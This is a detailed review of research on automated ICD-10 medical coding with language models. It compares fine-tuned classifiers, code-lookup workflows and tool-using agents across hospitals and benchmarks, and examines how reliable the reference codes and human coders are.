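One hospital has reported a much higher score. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 125,820 discharge summaries from a medical center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, produced between April 2019 and March 2021. Taiwan also uses ICD-10-CM, and the summaries contained 11,991 different diagnosis codes. The team trained on 80% of the summaries, used 10% for tuning and held back 10% for testing.

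Dai and colleagues wanted to choose a model without the expense of fine-tuning every candidate, so they had five open models describe each of the hospital's 50 most common codes. For every pair of descriptions, another small language model judged which was better or called a tie. They then fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each language model a strength such that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's. BioMistral, a medical version of the open model Mistral 7B, had a strength of 0.441 and Llama 2 had 0.124, so the judge should prefer BioMistral about 78% of the time.

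Dai and colleagues fine-tuned all five models anyway, and their ranking from the contest held. BioMistral came first with a micro F1 of 0.780 and PubMedGPT-2 last with 0.663. The four models with 7 billion parameters all scored between 0.749 and 0.780, so the contest was mainly useful for ruling out PubMedGPT-2. That model has about a ninth as many parameters as the others, and Dai and colleagues could have predicted its weaker performance from its size.

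They also removed near-duplicate summaries, which had very similar text and identical codes. This shrank the training set by about 15%, cut training time by 10% and raised F1 slightly, to 0.786.

The hospital's summaries follow a standard template, and the team used five of its sections: discharge diagnosis, medical history, operation note, pathology report and treatment course. The prompt gives each section its own heading and marks missing ones "Nil". A single model trained this way handled whatever sections a chart had, while models trained on one fixed combination did well only on charts with that combination.

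Medical history helped more than any other added section. Dai and colleagues warn that it mixes current conditions with old ones that coders shouldn't bill, so a model that relies on it too heavily may assign extra codes. With all five sections, F1 reached 0.798, less than two points above the model that saw only the discharge diagnosis.

### Why the Taiwanese score is so high

The physician has already named the patient's main conditions in the discharge diagnosis section. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, includes a sample whose discharge diagnosis section lists a fracture of the right radius near the wrist, a swollen left kidney and recurrent cervical cancer that has spread to a muscle near the hip. A model still has to turn those phrases into codes and get the side and subtype right. But the physician has done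 much of the coder's harder job, which is to work out from pages of notes which conditions the patient had and which ones to code. The list isn't complete, though, because high blood pressure appears only under medical history.

MIMIC summaries also have a block of discharge diagnoses, and the program Wang and colleagues use to shorten long notes is designed to keep it, so the difference from the Kaohsiung summaries is one of degree. MIMIC notes can run to thousands of tokens, while about 85% of the Kaohsiung training summaries fit within 2,048. The MIMIC score, unlike the Taiwanese one, also counts procedure codes. Neither team ran its model on the other's charts, and every version that Dai and colleagues tested had the diagnosis list in its input, so the list could account for most of the 20-point gap or only a little of it.

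PLM-ICD, which was slightly ahead on MIMIC-IV, had an F1 of 0.678 in Kaohsiung, 10 points behind BioMistral. A short list of named diagnoses may suit a language model already trained on medical vocabulary. PLM-ICD's precision was higher than its recall (0.763 against 0.610), which suggests that its threshold wasn't set to maximize F1. Wang and colleagues did tune theirs that way.

### The same model at a second hospital

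Dai and colleagues then ran their model, without retraining, on newer charts from Kaohsiung and on charts from a hospital in Taitung, in eastern Taiwan.

| Charts | F1, diagnosis list only | F1, all sections, near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, 2019–2021 (held-out test) | 0.780 | 0.798 |
| Kaohsiung, late 2024 | 0.754 | 0.779 |
| Taitung, 2021–2022 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The model's accuracy held up well over time at its home hospital. The 2024 score may be a little inflated, because the charts come from a trial in which coders could often see a model's suggestions when they chose the codes. At Taitung, F1 was about 16 points lower than on the original test. The main diagnosis matters most for payment, and the model matched it on 57% of charts there, compared with 73% of the late-2024 charts in Kaohsiung, according to Dai and colleagues' earlier paper.

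Dai and colleagues give several reasons for the drop. Some of the codes at Taitung never occurred in the training data, including Z86.16, a personal history of COVID-19, which the model could not learn from charts that ended in March 2021. The two regions also see different mixes of conditions. Taitung's physicians spread the relevant details over the whole summary, while Kaohsiung's put most of them in the diagnosis list. The model did worse where the list contained fewer of these details, which fits the idea that the list makes the task easier. The team also mentions that long notes were cut, but that can't explain much at Taitung, where every summary was well under the limit.

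The larger language models are described as the more robust choice, and they clearly are compared with some older systems. The precision of a classifier based on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, fell to 0.137 at Taitung. The advantage over PLM-ICD is less clear. PLM-ICD lost about 10 points between the Kaohsiung test and Taitung, while BioMistral, reading the same section, lost 16. BioMistral was still ahead at Taitung, but by 5 points instead of 10.

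These two hospitals are in the same country and use the same code list and document standard, so the 16-point loss is probably not the worst case. The results support training on a hospital's own charts, which also keeps the records in-house, but a small hospital may not have 100,000 coded summaries. Dai and colleagues didn't try adding Taitung charts to the training set, so it's unclear from their study whether a few hundred would recover most of the loss or it would take tens of thousands.

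### Few studies test outside the training hospital

Most developers never find out how far their scores would fall on outside data. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published from 2020 to 2025 and rated how widely each had tested its system. The ratings work out to 17 studies with limited or single-site data, two that combined several sources internally, and five with an external or cross-domain test. Testing on MIMIC doesn't solve this problem, since all its records come from one hospital. In 21 of the 24 studies, the system had not gone beyond research, and in the other three it had reached a pilot.

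Most of the evidence also comes from hospital stays, with 20 of the 24 studies using inpatient records and only three using outpatient notes. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, found that outpatient notes tend to be shorter, more fragmented and more ambiguous, which makes it particularly hard for a model to generalize to them. Many of the errors in their test were codes from the right family but not the exact code. A clinic can't bill those codes, so it would need to see results on outpatient notes before trusting a model trained on discharge summaries.

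## The case for looking codes up instead of memorising them

Fine-tuning, whether on synthetic or real charts, stores the code list in a model's weights. Clinical coders don't rely on memory like that, because the official guidelines require them to check both the Index and the Tabular List. To make software do the same, some researchers build lookup systems in which a language model searches the Index and the coding rules before it chooses a code.

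A lookup system needs no coded charts for training, so it cannot leak training notes, although it still reads every chart it codes. It can also assign codes that are missing from older charts, such as the code for a past COVID-19 infection, which Dai and colleagues' model never saw in training. When the code list changes each October, the developer can replace the reference files instead of collecting new examples.

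### How much of the list models remember

The argument usually starts from a test at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024). Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues collected the 15,950 different ICD-10-CM codes that the system had recorded in a year, gave four language models the description of each, and asked for the code. This is much easier than coding a chart, because the description already names the patient's condition in standard terms. GPT-4 did best and got 33.9% exactly right, while Llama 2 got 1.5%. No model reached 50% on the older ICD-9-CM codes or on procedure codes either.

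Some of the misses were close. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), a press release on the study, GPT-4 coded "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" as nodular prostate, omitting the detail about obstruction. The models also did better on codes that the hospitals used often. Two physicians graded answers for 200 ICD-10-CM codes, sampled to favour common ones, and judged 78% of GPT-4's answers exact or equivalent in meaning.

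GPT-4 is out of date, and newer models have memorised more codes. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian, without a code list. The model gave the right three-character category for 81% of them. The Mount Sinai test required the whole code, so comparing GPT-4's 34% there with this 81% probably overstates the progress.

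Coding whole records is harder. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests models on 2,755 de-identified hospital records, each coded independently by two certified coders who then settled their differences. The coders could use a commercial lookup tool, while the models had only the records and a prompt, as far as Vals AI describes the setup. On October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57% accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had 58.80%. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) gives the best score in February as 55.92%. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 49.80% and GPT-6 Astra 48.49%, about the same as GPT-5 from 2025.

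Most errors on MedCode were diagnoses that the model left out. Even when Vals AI compared only the categories, the best models did poorly. This weakens the argument for lookup, since an index helps a model find a code only after the model has identified the condition in the record.

Small models still invent many codes. In *Laya-IsoToken* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B coded MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with 26,085 possible codes, and 70.3% of the codes it wrote were invalid. Its micro F1 was 0.12. When a separate, fast program proposed valid codes and the model only checked them, the invalid codes disappeared and micro F1 rose to 0.32.

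Near misses can also come from a change of edition. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) reports that a model given the descriptions of the right codes still lost points when it wrote the codes out, for example by writing M54.50 where the reference had M54.5. M54.5 (low back pain) stopped being a billable code in October 2021, when three codes replaced it in the US list, and M54.50 is the current code for unspecified low back pain. A model that works from memory may mix editions, while a lookup system uses whichever edition the developer has loaded.

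### A workflow in four fixed steps

Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built a lookup system modeled on the way Britain's National Health Service teaches coding. Their code repository has the name CodeSeeker, which later work also uses for the system. It runs one language model through four steps, with a different prompt for each:

1. Analyze: the model copies out the passages in the chart that might justify a code.
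2. Locate: a search program finds the ten Index terms closest in meaning to each passage, and the model picks the ones that fit. A passage about sepsis could lead to A22.7, listed under anthrax, or to T81.44, listed under complications of a procedure.
3. Assign: the model compares the candidate codes with the chart and with the guidelines for the relevant chapters, and keeps the codes that apply.
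4. Verify: the model checks those codes against the notes in the Tabular List, drops any that can't appear together and puts the rest in order.

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested CodeSeeker on MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III charts in which annotators had marked the text that supports each code. The first step alone had a recall of 0.62 and a precision of 0.06. The later steps removed enough wrong codes to raise precision to 0.40, but they also removed some correct ones, which lowered recall to 0.47.

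With the largest model tested, CodeSeeker had a micro F1 of 0.43 and a macro F1 of 0.28, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for the classifier PLM-ICD. CodeSeeker was therefore behind overall but slightly ahead when rare codes counted as much as common ones. Both systems chose from only about 1,000 codes in this comparison. Motzfeldt and colleagues stress that CodeSeeker can handle the full list of 70,000, but they report full-list results only for a smaller model. That model's micro F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 on the longer list, and its macro F1 from 0.24 to 0.14.

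CodeSeeker missed some codes because its first step often skipped short phrases such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke) or "quit smoking". For cancers, injuries and the causes of injuries, its search often failed to find the right Index term even when it started from the passage that a human annotator had marked.

### An agent that picks its own steps

A coder who reads a rule in the Tabular List may have to go back to the Index for a second code. CodeSeeker can't do that, because its steps run in a fixed order. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, therefore built an agent, a language model that chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. It has nine tools:

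- four that search the Index and the separate tables for drugs, tumors and external causes of injury
- one that lists the more specific codes under a given code
- one that shows a code's full entry in the Tabular List
- one that retrieves sections of the official guidelines
- one that asks PLM-ICD for suggestions, which Yock and colleagues switched off for their main results
- one that submits the final codes

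The submission tool rejects any code that did not appear in an earlier search. The agent therefore can't submit an invented code, or even a real one that it recalled without looking it up.

In one example, the patient had pain in the lower right abdomen and a discharge diagnosis of "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". Claude Opus 4.6 looked up both conditions and picked K35.80 for the appendicitis, since the chart mentioned no peritonitis. It then retrieved the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, under which a hospital codes both conditions as if confirmed. It did not code the swollen lymph nodes or the high white cell count because it treated them as part of the inflammation. It also added a code for sleep apnea, which appeared in the patient's history but not in the reference codes. Two of its three codes were right, for an F1 of 0.80, after 14 tool calls in 80 seconds.

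### Rare codes and injuries

Yock and colleagues ran two tests on MIMIC-IV. For the first they drew 150 discharge summaries in three equal groups, according to how often each summary's rarest code occurred in the training data. Codes with up to 100 occurrences were "rare", those with 101 to 1,000 "uncommon" and the others "common". The second test used 153 summaries with at least one code for an injury, a poisoning or an external cause such as a fall, and scored those codes. These are all micro F1 scores:

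| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injury codes: rare | Injury codes: uncommon | Injury codes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 | – | – | – |
| Free agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
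| Free agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

On rare codes, CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as PLM-ICD, a gap far too large to be chance. This is the best evidence for lookup. But the same workflow with GPT-5.2 scored only 0.341, so much of the result comes from the language model. Yock and colleagues don't explain why the fixed workflow beat their more flexible agent here.

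PLM-ICD was still ahead on common codes, which matter more to the total. Yock and colleagues picked the summaries to include plenty of rare codes, but only about 10% of the reference codes were rare, while 61% were common.

Lookup tools roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on rare codes, mostly by preventing wrong answers. The share of rare reference codes it found rose from 32% to 40%, while its precision rose from 0.13 to 0.32. On common codes the benefit was smaller, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly better without tools (0.566 against 0.546).

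The ranking reverses for injuries. A patient who falls and breaks a wrist can need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place where it happened. CodeSeeker got almost none of these codes. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed search, which starts from passages in the chart and so can't find a code that a rule requires if nothing in the chart matches it. That explains the missing place codes better than the missing fracture codes, which the ordinary Index covers. They didn't trace CodeSeeker's own misses.

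Most of the injury and external-cause codes the agent missed had never come up in any of its searches. The share ranged from 66% for codes describing the injury itself to 86% for codes describing how it happened. Wrong seventh characters accounted for at most 3% of the misses, so the agent could usually complete a code once a search had found the right entry.

PLM-ICD, which doesn't look codes up, still beat the agent on both common and uncommon injury codes. Yock and colleagues write that the agent led on uncommon ones, but their table shows PLM-ICD slightly ahead. One possible reason for PLM-ICD's lead is that it was trained on coding from the same Boston hospital. US guidelines encourage external-cause codes but set no national requirement to report them, so which ones appear on a chart depends partly on local habit. The prompt may also have hurt the agent's results by instructing it to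 assign Y92.9 when the chart doesn't state where the injury happened. Under the official guidelines, coders should not use Y92.9 in that case.

### Valid codes that are wrong

The rule against submitting undiscovered codes removes one kind of error but leaves a larger one, which is submitting real codes that don't belong on the chart. Across the models that Yock and colleagues tested, 74% to 95% of the wrong codes were ones that the agent had checked in the Tabular List before submitting them.

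*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with a different design. GPT-5 lists codes for a chart, and a program checks whether each one is in a reference table. A second GPT-5 prompt reviews the list against the chart, for up to three rounds. On MIMIC-IV, 99.86% of the diagnosis codes were in the table. But on 500 MIMIC-IV summaries, the system's precision averaged 0.38 and its recall 0.49, with a per-chart F1 of 0.41. More than half of the codes it assigned were real codes that the hospital hadn't recorded for that stay.

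Some of the codes counted in that 99.86% may not be valid. The table has 192,214 entries, more than twice the number of codes in the current ICD-10-CM list, so it presumably includes headings or alternative terms that nobody can bill. Ghaffari and colleagues also say that a code's presence in the table is no evidence that it is clinically correct. On 250 summaries, a single GPT-5 call had an F1 of 0.41, and the version with table checks and review had 0.40. The review found more of the reference codes but added more wrong ones.

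Ghaffari and colleagues check codes after the model has written them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, search first, and their results suggest that this works better if the search is good. Their system has GPT-4o rewrite each condition in standard terms, so that "CKD stage 3b" becomes "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". It then searches down the official code hierarchy, ranks the results and has GPT-4o make the final choice with the relevant coding rules in the prompt. On MDACE, the search produced an average of 467 candidates per chart, which included 73% of the reference codes. Ranking cut this to 49 candidates and the final choice to 10, which included 53% of the reference codes.

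On 500 MIMIC-IV summaries with the full code list, this system had a micro F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o without any lookup and 0.25 for CodeSeeker's workflow. A lookup system can therefore do worse than asking the model directly, at least with an older model like GPT-4o. These scores are all well below the roughly 0.59 that fine-tuned models reach on MIMIC-IV, though the samples and code lists differ.

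Choosing a code from a short list is fairly easy when the condition is already clearly stated. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, using a simpler code system for primary care. A search engine supplied the candidate codes, and 28 of the models had an F1 above 0.8 without fine-tuning. Hospital charts don't separate conditions into short phrases, and the lower scores on MIMIC suggest that reading the chart is now the harder part.

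### The reply from those who fine-tune

Developers who fine-tune models can fairly object that lookup is slow and complicated. Yock and colleagues' agent averaged 204 seconds and 64 tool calls per summary with Claude Opus 4.6, and 91 seconds with GPT-5.2. With the four other models they tried, between 6% and 18% of sessions failed because of timeouts, errors or endless loops. Even 204 seconds is quick compared with the half hour that Motzfeldt and colleagues cite for a human coder on an inpatient case. The delay matters more for a clinic with thousands of short visits, where a classifier could answer almost instantly.

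As a compromise, Kopanichuk and colleagues trained a small model on 8,552 Russian diagnosis phrases to list ten likely categories, and the list contained the right one 93% of the time. Another trained component decides whether to send the case to a large language model, which then picks from the ten. The combined system used the large model for 32% of phrases and got 83% right, compared with 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol working on every phrase. That difference is only about 33 phrases out of 1,511, so the reduction in large-model calls is the more convincing result.

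Fine-tuned and lookup systems don't always combine so well. When Yock and colleagues let their agent query PLM-ICD for suggestions, GPT-5.2 did better on rare codes and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 made 31% fewer Index searches and checked the suggestions instead. On rare and uncommon injury codes, both models did worse with the suggestions.

Lookup also depends on good reference material. The federal Index and Tabular List are free, but clinicians don't write in their terms, so someone has to match clinicians' wording to them. IMO Health sells a terminology that does this. Writing for the company in *LLMs excel in medical coding with terminology, clinical AI*, Jingqi Wang reports that the best off-the-shelf model got 55% of ICD-10-CM codes right and the company's system got 92% on the same data. These figures are hard to judge because IMO Health describes the test only as "a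 typical dataset". Wang is more informative about the effort involved, reporting that the company's staff have spent hundreds of thousands of hours over three decades building and updating the terminology.

A model can get some of the benefit of lookup without searching. The one Cheng and colleagues trained can't invent codes either, though it would need retraining to learn when to use the codes added each October.

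## Who decides which codes are correct

The meaning of an F1 score depends on who produced the reference codes. A search program and a language model produced them for Veradigm's synthetic charts. The hospital's own coders produced MIMIC's codes when preparing bills. For a few newer test sets, researchers paid coders to read each note. All three kinds of reference contain errors and judgment calls, and a model trained on a reference learns those too.

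### The expert review of 100 synthetic charts

Cook and colleagues had clinical experts check the pipeline's labels on 100 synthetic charts covering the three groups of codes the team considered hard: advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances. The experts accepted or rejected each code the pipeline had proposed and gave written reasons for rejections. The accepted codes became the reference. The team then removed the model's predictions outside the three groups and scored the rest, averaging over charts.

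| What has to match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (first three characters) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Exact code | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

About two-thirds of the codes the model assigned were not on the experts' list. Cook and colleagues conclude that the model finds the relevant conditions well but lists too many codes, and that a human coder could remove the extra ones.

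The design of the review inflates the recall figure. The experts judged only codes that the pipeline had proposed, so a code that the pipeline missed could not enter the reference. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chart documents both frailty (R54) and a history of falls (Z91.81), but the pipeline proposed only R54. A model that returns only R54 gets a perfect score, while one that returns both codes has a precision of 0.50 because Z91.81 counts as an error. The fine-tuned model learned from the pipeline's labels, so it probably tends to miss the same codes.

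The low precision needs a different explanation. On held-out charts, scored against the pipeline's own labels, the same model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.84 on these three groups of codes. Against the experts' list, recall was nearly the same, but precision was less than half as high. The two sets of figures use different averaging methods, but the gap in precision is large.

This would happen if the experts had rejected most of the pipeline's labels and the model had learned to reproduce them anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the pipeline proposes 100 codes, the model also assigns 100, and 85 of them match. The experts accept 37 of the pipeline's codes, at the same rate for those the model matched as for the rest. The model then has 37% of 85, or 31.45, accepted codes. The second column of the table below shows a rival explanation, in which the pipeline's labels are all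 good and the model adds many codes of its own.

| | Pipeline often wrong | Model adds codes |
|---|---|---|
| Codes the pipeline proposed | 100 | 37 |
| Codes the experts accepted | 37 | 37 |
| Codes the model assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted codes among the model's | 31.45 | 32 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Both columns come close to the published result, so the review's scores alone can't show which explanation is right. The acceptance rate would show this, but Cook and colleagues don't report it, although the experts judged every label. The scores on held-out charts favor the first explanation, because the model's precision against the pipeline's labels could not have been 0.85 if it habitually added two codes for every one the pipeline proposed. However, the 100 reviewed charts may have been unusual, and the paper doesn't say how the team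 picked them or whether the model had trained on them.

Another possible explanation is that the reference left out correct codes. The team kept the model's predictions from all three groups of codes, so if the reference for a frailty chart contained only frailty codes, a correct code for housing problems on that chart would count as an error. The reviewers may also have been very strict. Cook and colleagues don't publish the reasons for rejection, which would show whether the typical problem was a wrong final digit or a condition that the chart didn't support. The category scores don't show this either, because the protocol describes no way to correct a label. A code with one wrong digit would be dropped from the reference, and its category could be lost with it.

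The paper also doesn't give the number of reviewers or how often they agreed. Two of the three people it credits with developing the reference code sets also led the review. If anything, that would presumably have made them more lenient toward the labels, which makes the low precision more worrying. The model most likely learned many of the labeler's mistakes, at least in these three groups. If so, part of its F1 of 0.70 on the main test comes from repeating them.

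### The codes a hospital billed

MIMIC's reference codes come from professionals who coded real patients, but they also contain errors. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, looked for conditions that the hospital had not coded in MIMIC-III. They used a text-matching program to search the lists of discharge diagnoses, which 92% of the summaries contain, for the 400 most frequent ICD-9 codes. They counted each uncoded condition the program found as a possible omission. A qualified coder and a PhD student checked a sample of these and judged 88% of them correct.

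For each of the ten most frequent codes, between 0 and 35% of occurrences were missing. The most frequent code, ordinary high blood pressure, was missing 3,312 times, or in 16% of cases. The study's headline figure, under-coding of "up to 35%", is therefore the worst result among ten codes. Some of the apparent omissions may not be real. For example, the program often flagged unspecified septicemia where the hospital may have coded a more specific infection described elsewhere in the note. But Searle and colleagues searched only one section of each summary, so they would have missed uncoded conditions mentioned only in other sections.

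These records come from intensive care between 2001 and 2012, so the percentages don't transfer to current coding. The tendency for longer diagnosis lists to have more omissions may still hold. Searle and colleagues point out that coders work to strict time schedules. When the reference omits a code, a model that correctly assigns it is marked wrong.

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse problem, codes with no visible support. Professional coders hired for the study recoded 302 MIMIC-III hospital stays from the notes and marked the evidence for each code. They confirmed only 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 codes, or 45%, and added about 3.5 new ones per stay. They could see the hospital's codes and went back to the chart for any they hadn't found, so codes they overlooked probably explain little of the gap. Missing notes explain more. Over a third of the stays lacked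 notes on operations, and the procedure codes that couldn't be checked as a result made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. Without those, the confirmed share rises to about 55%. The coding rules had also changed between the original coding and the recoding.

Scored against the hospital's codes, these professionals would have a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.55. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the classifier PLM-ICD reached an F1 of 0.60 on MIMIC-III, though on a different set of charts and codes. A classifier can score higher than outside professionals on this measure because it has trained on tens of thousands of the same hospital's summaries and learned that hospital's coding habits.

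An earlier comparison found a much bigger gap. In *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) asked two certified coders to code 508 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They measured agreement with the hospital's codes by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. Their model scored 42%, 3.9 times the coders' score, which puts the coders at about 11%.

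That figure probably makes the coders look worse than they are. They had to pick codes from a list of 4,075 on a basic web page. The work took about 30 hours, so each coder spent at most about seven minutes per summary, while Kim and Ganapathi give a typical pace of 24 minutes per inpatient chart. Kim and Ganapathi describe the model as having passed the human baseline but say they aren't claiming superhuman accuracy. They didn't compare the two coders with each other, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the hospital's codes and how much from the coders.

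Many of the codes in MIMIC-IV also lack support in the discharge summaries. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model search the summaries for a passage supporting each code, with the option to return no passage. They attribute the missing support to the hospital's coders having used other clinical notes that the dataset leaves out.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the codes had no support in the summaries. A model that read every summary perfectly and coded only what it found would have a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. The best F1 scores on MIMIC-IV are around 0.60, so unsupported codes at that rate would explain only part of the shortfall. A model can also raise its score by learning which unsupported codes the hospital tends to add, but this doesn't make the bill more accurate. Yock and colleagues caution that such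 labels make the absolute F1 values on MIMIC-IV uncertain. Zhang and colleagues went further and used MIMIC-IV only for training.

A reference can also be out of date. In the low back pain example from *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, the model lost points for assigning the current code.

### How often coders agree

Even careful coders with the same chart often choose different codes. Searle and colleagues cite two reviews of coding in British hospitals, one that found accuracy between 50 and 98% and another that found error rates between 1 and 46%. The first review combined audits that used different methods, and some of the people checking the codes were not qualified coders, so part of its range comes from how the audits were done.

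Before the MDACE coders started on the main set, two hospital coders independently coded the same three charts, and so did two coders who specialize in physicians' bills. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues measured each pair's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The hospital pair scored 0.53 and the other pair 0.24. Some of the disagreement was superficial, because the measure also covers the evidence coders marked in the charts, and they had marked the same fact in different places. Some involved codes that aren't essential for billing, such as symptoms and external causes of injury, which one coder included and another left out. One of the coders of physicians' bills was also inexperienced.

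After the coders reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disagreements, alpha rose to 0.97 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second. Colleagues who confer can agree on a convention, but a pair in another office might choose a different one.

In *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents*, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) gave five coders 100 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. For each summary, they named one of five categories, such as sepsis, and asked whether it applied. The hospital had recorded that category as the main diagnosis in every case, so the expected answer was always yes. The coders said yes to 10, 15, 22, 35 and 47 of the 100. For sepsis, three of the five coders said yes to none of the 32 summaries. GPT-4 said yes to 22 of the 100, the same number as the median coder.

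These numbers don't measure ordinary coding accuracy, because the researchers chose summaries in which two automatic methods had already failed to find the diagnosis. The coders also saw only the summary and could not ask a physician. The hospital may have had better evidence elsewhere in the chart, or its code may have been wrong. The spread among the five coders, from 10 to 47, is more informative because they all answered the same yes-or-no question about the same text.

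Raters agree much better when the task is small. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, two raters assigned short diagnosis entries to a list of 105 codes, some of which cover several ICD-10 categories. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is also adjusted for chance, was at least 0.81 for 69 of the codes and 0.97 for high blood pressure. The general practitioners had already named the condition, and the raters did not have to choose among 70,000 codes or decide which of a patient's problems to leave out.

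### An outpatient benchmark with two annotators

In October 2025, researchers from Cambridge and Amazon released a test set designed to avoid the problems with hospital billing codes. For *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes, and the team resolved disagreements by arbitration. The researchers used 67 notes for training, 20 for tuning and 120 for testing. The paper doesn't report how often the two experts agreed before arbitration, so there is no human score to compare the models with.

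The F1 scores, averaged over the 120 test notes, were as follows:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (later version), one-line prompt | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier version), detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned on the 67 training notes | 0.57 |
| The same, with a second model checking each code against related ones | 0.58 |

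Fine-tuning on 67 notes raised Haiku's F1 from 0.41 to 0.57. That is very few examples for learning a list of 70,000 codes, so the notes more likely taught the model what the two experts considered worth coding and how to format the answer. The last two rows differ by less than a point, which means little on 120 notes.

The models mostly assigned too many codes. One coded difficulty walking even though the patient had a displaced spinal disc that explained it. Others coded suspected conditions, which outpatient coders are not allowed to do. One mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and assigned a diabetes code. In these cases the models broke explicit rules or misread the note, so a different pair of experts would presumably have rejected the codes too.

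Newer systems score higher. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.67 for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.62 for a lookup system built on GPT-5. They calculate F1 on the pooled codes of all notes instead of averaging the scores of individual notes, so their results aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

These notes describe fictional patients and come from *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset built from encounters created for marketing demonstrations. In about half of the encounters, a doctor and a volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms. Medical experts wrote the others as scripts, some with spoken commands to a virtual assistant. Software drafted the clinical notes, and medical scribes or physicians checked and rewrote them.

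Yim and colleagues then deleted many details that had no basis in the conversation, such as vital signs. They deliberately kept some others, such as "type II" after "diabetes" when nobody had mentioned the type. Coders need that kind of detail, and real notes often lack it. The final notes average about 490 tokens, compared with thousands for some MIMIC summaries.

Coders and models read the same complete role-played notes, so a code can't depend on a page that the model never sees. This makes the benchmark a fairer test of coding skill than MIMIC, although its notes are tidier than those a clinic would produce.

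### When a second team codes the same notes

Another group had already coded notes from the same dataset, with a single coder per note. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, compared the two sets of codes on 110 notes and found a Jaccard similarity of 73%, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.84 if one set is treated as the model's output and the other as the reference. They then had clinical coders audit every code and removed those the auditors couldn't defend, but the similarity rose only to 77%.

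In one example, the two teams had no code in common. Both coded the patient's constipation, one as K59.00 (unspecified) and the other as K59.09 (other constipation). One added a code for not being vaccinated against COVID-19 and the other a code for quadriplegia. An auditor found all four codes defensible, yet either team would score zero if graded against the other.

Shing and colleagues, who work at Amazon, attribute much of this disagreement to coding style, meaning a coder's or site's habits about what to include. To test the idea, they had a language model rate up to 150 coded notes from each of five sources on ten scales. One scale, for instance, runs from coding only the main complaint to coding every problem in the record. They put the average ratings into the prompt as written instructions and had Claude Opus 4.8 code other notes from the same source. They did this with a plain prompt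 and with a more carefully optimized one. The table gives the F1 scores for diagnosis codes:

| Source of notes and reference codes | Plain prompt | Plain, with style | Optimized prompt | Optimized, with style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient benchmark, two annotators | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| The same dataset, single coder | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
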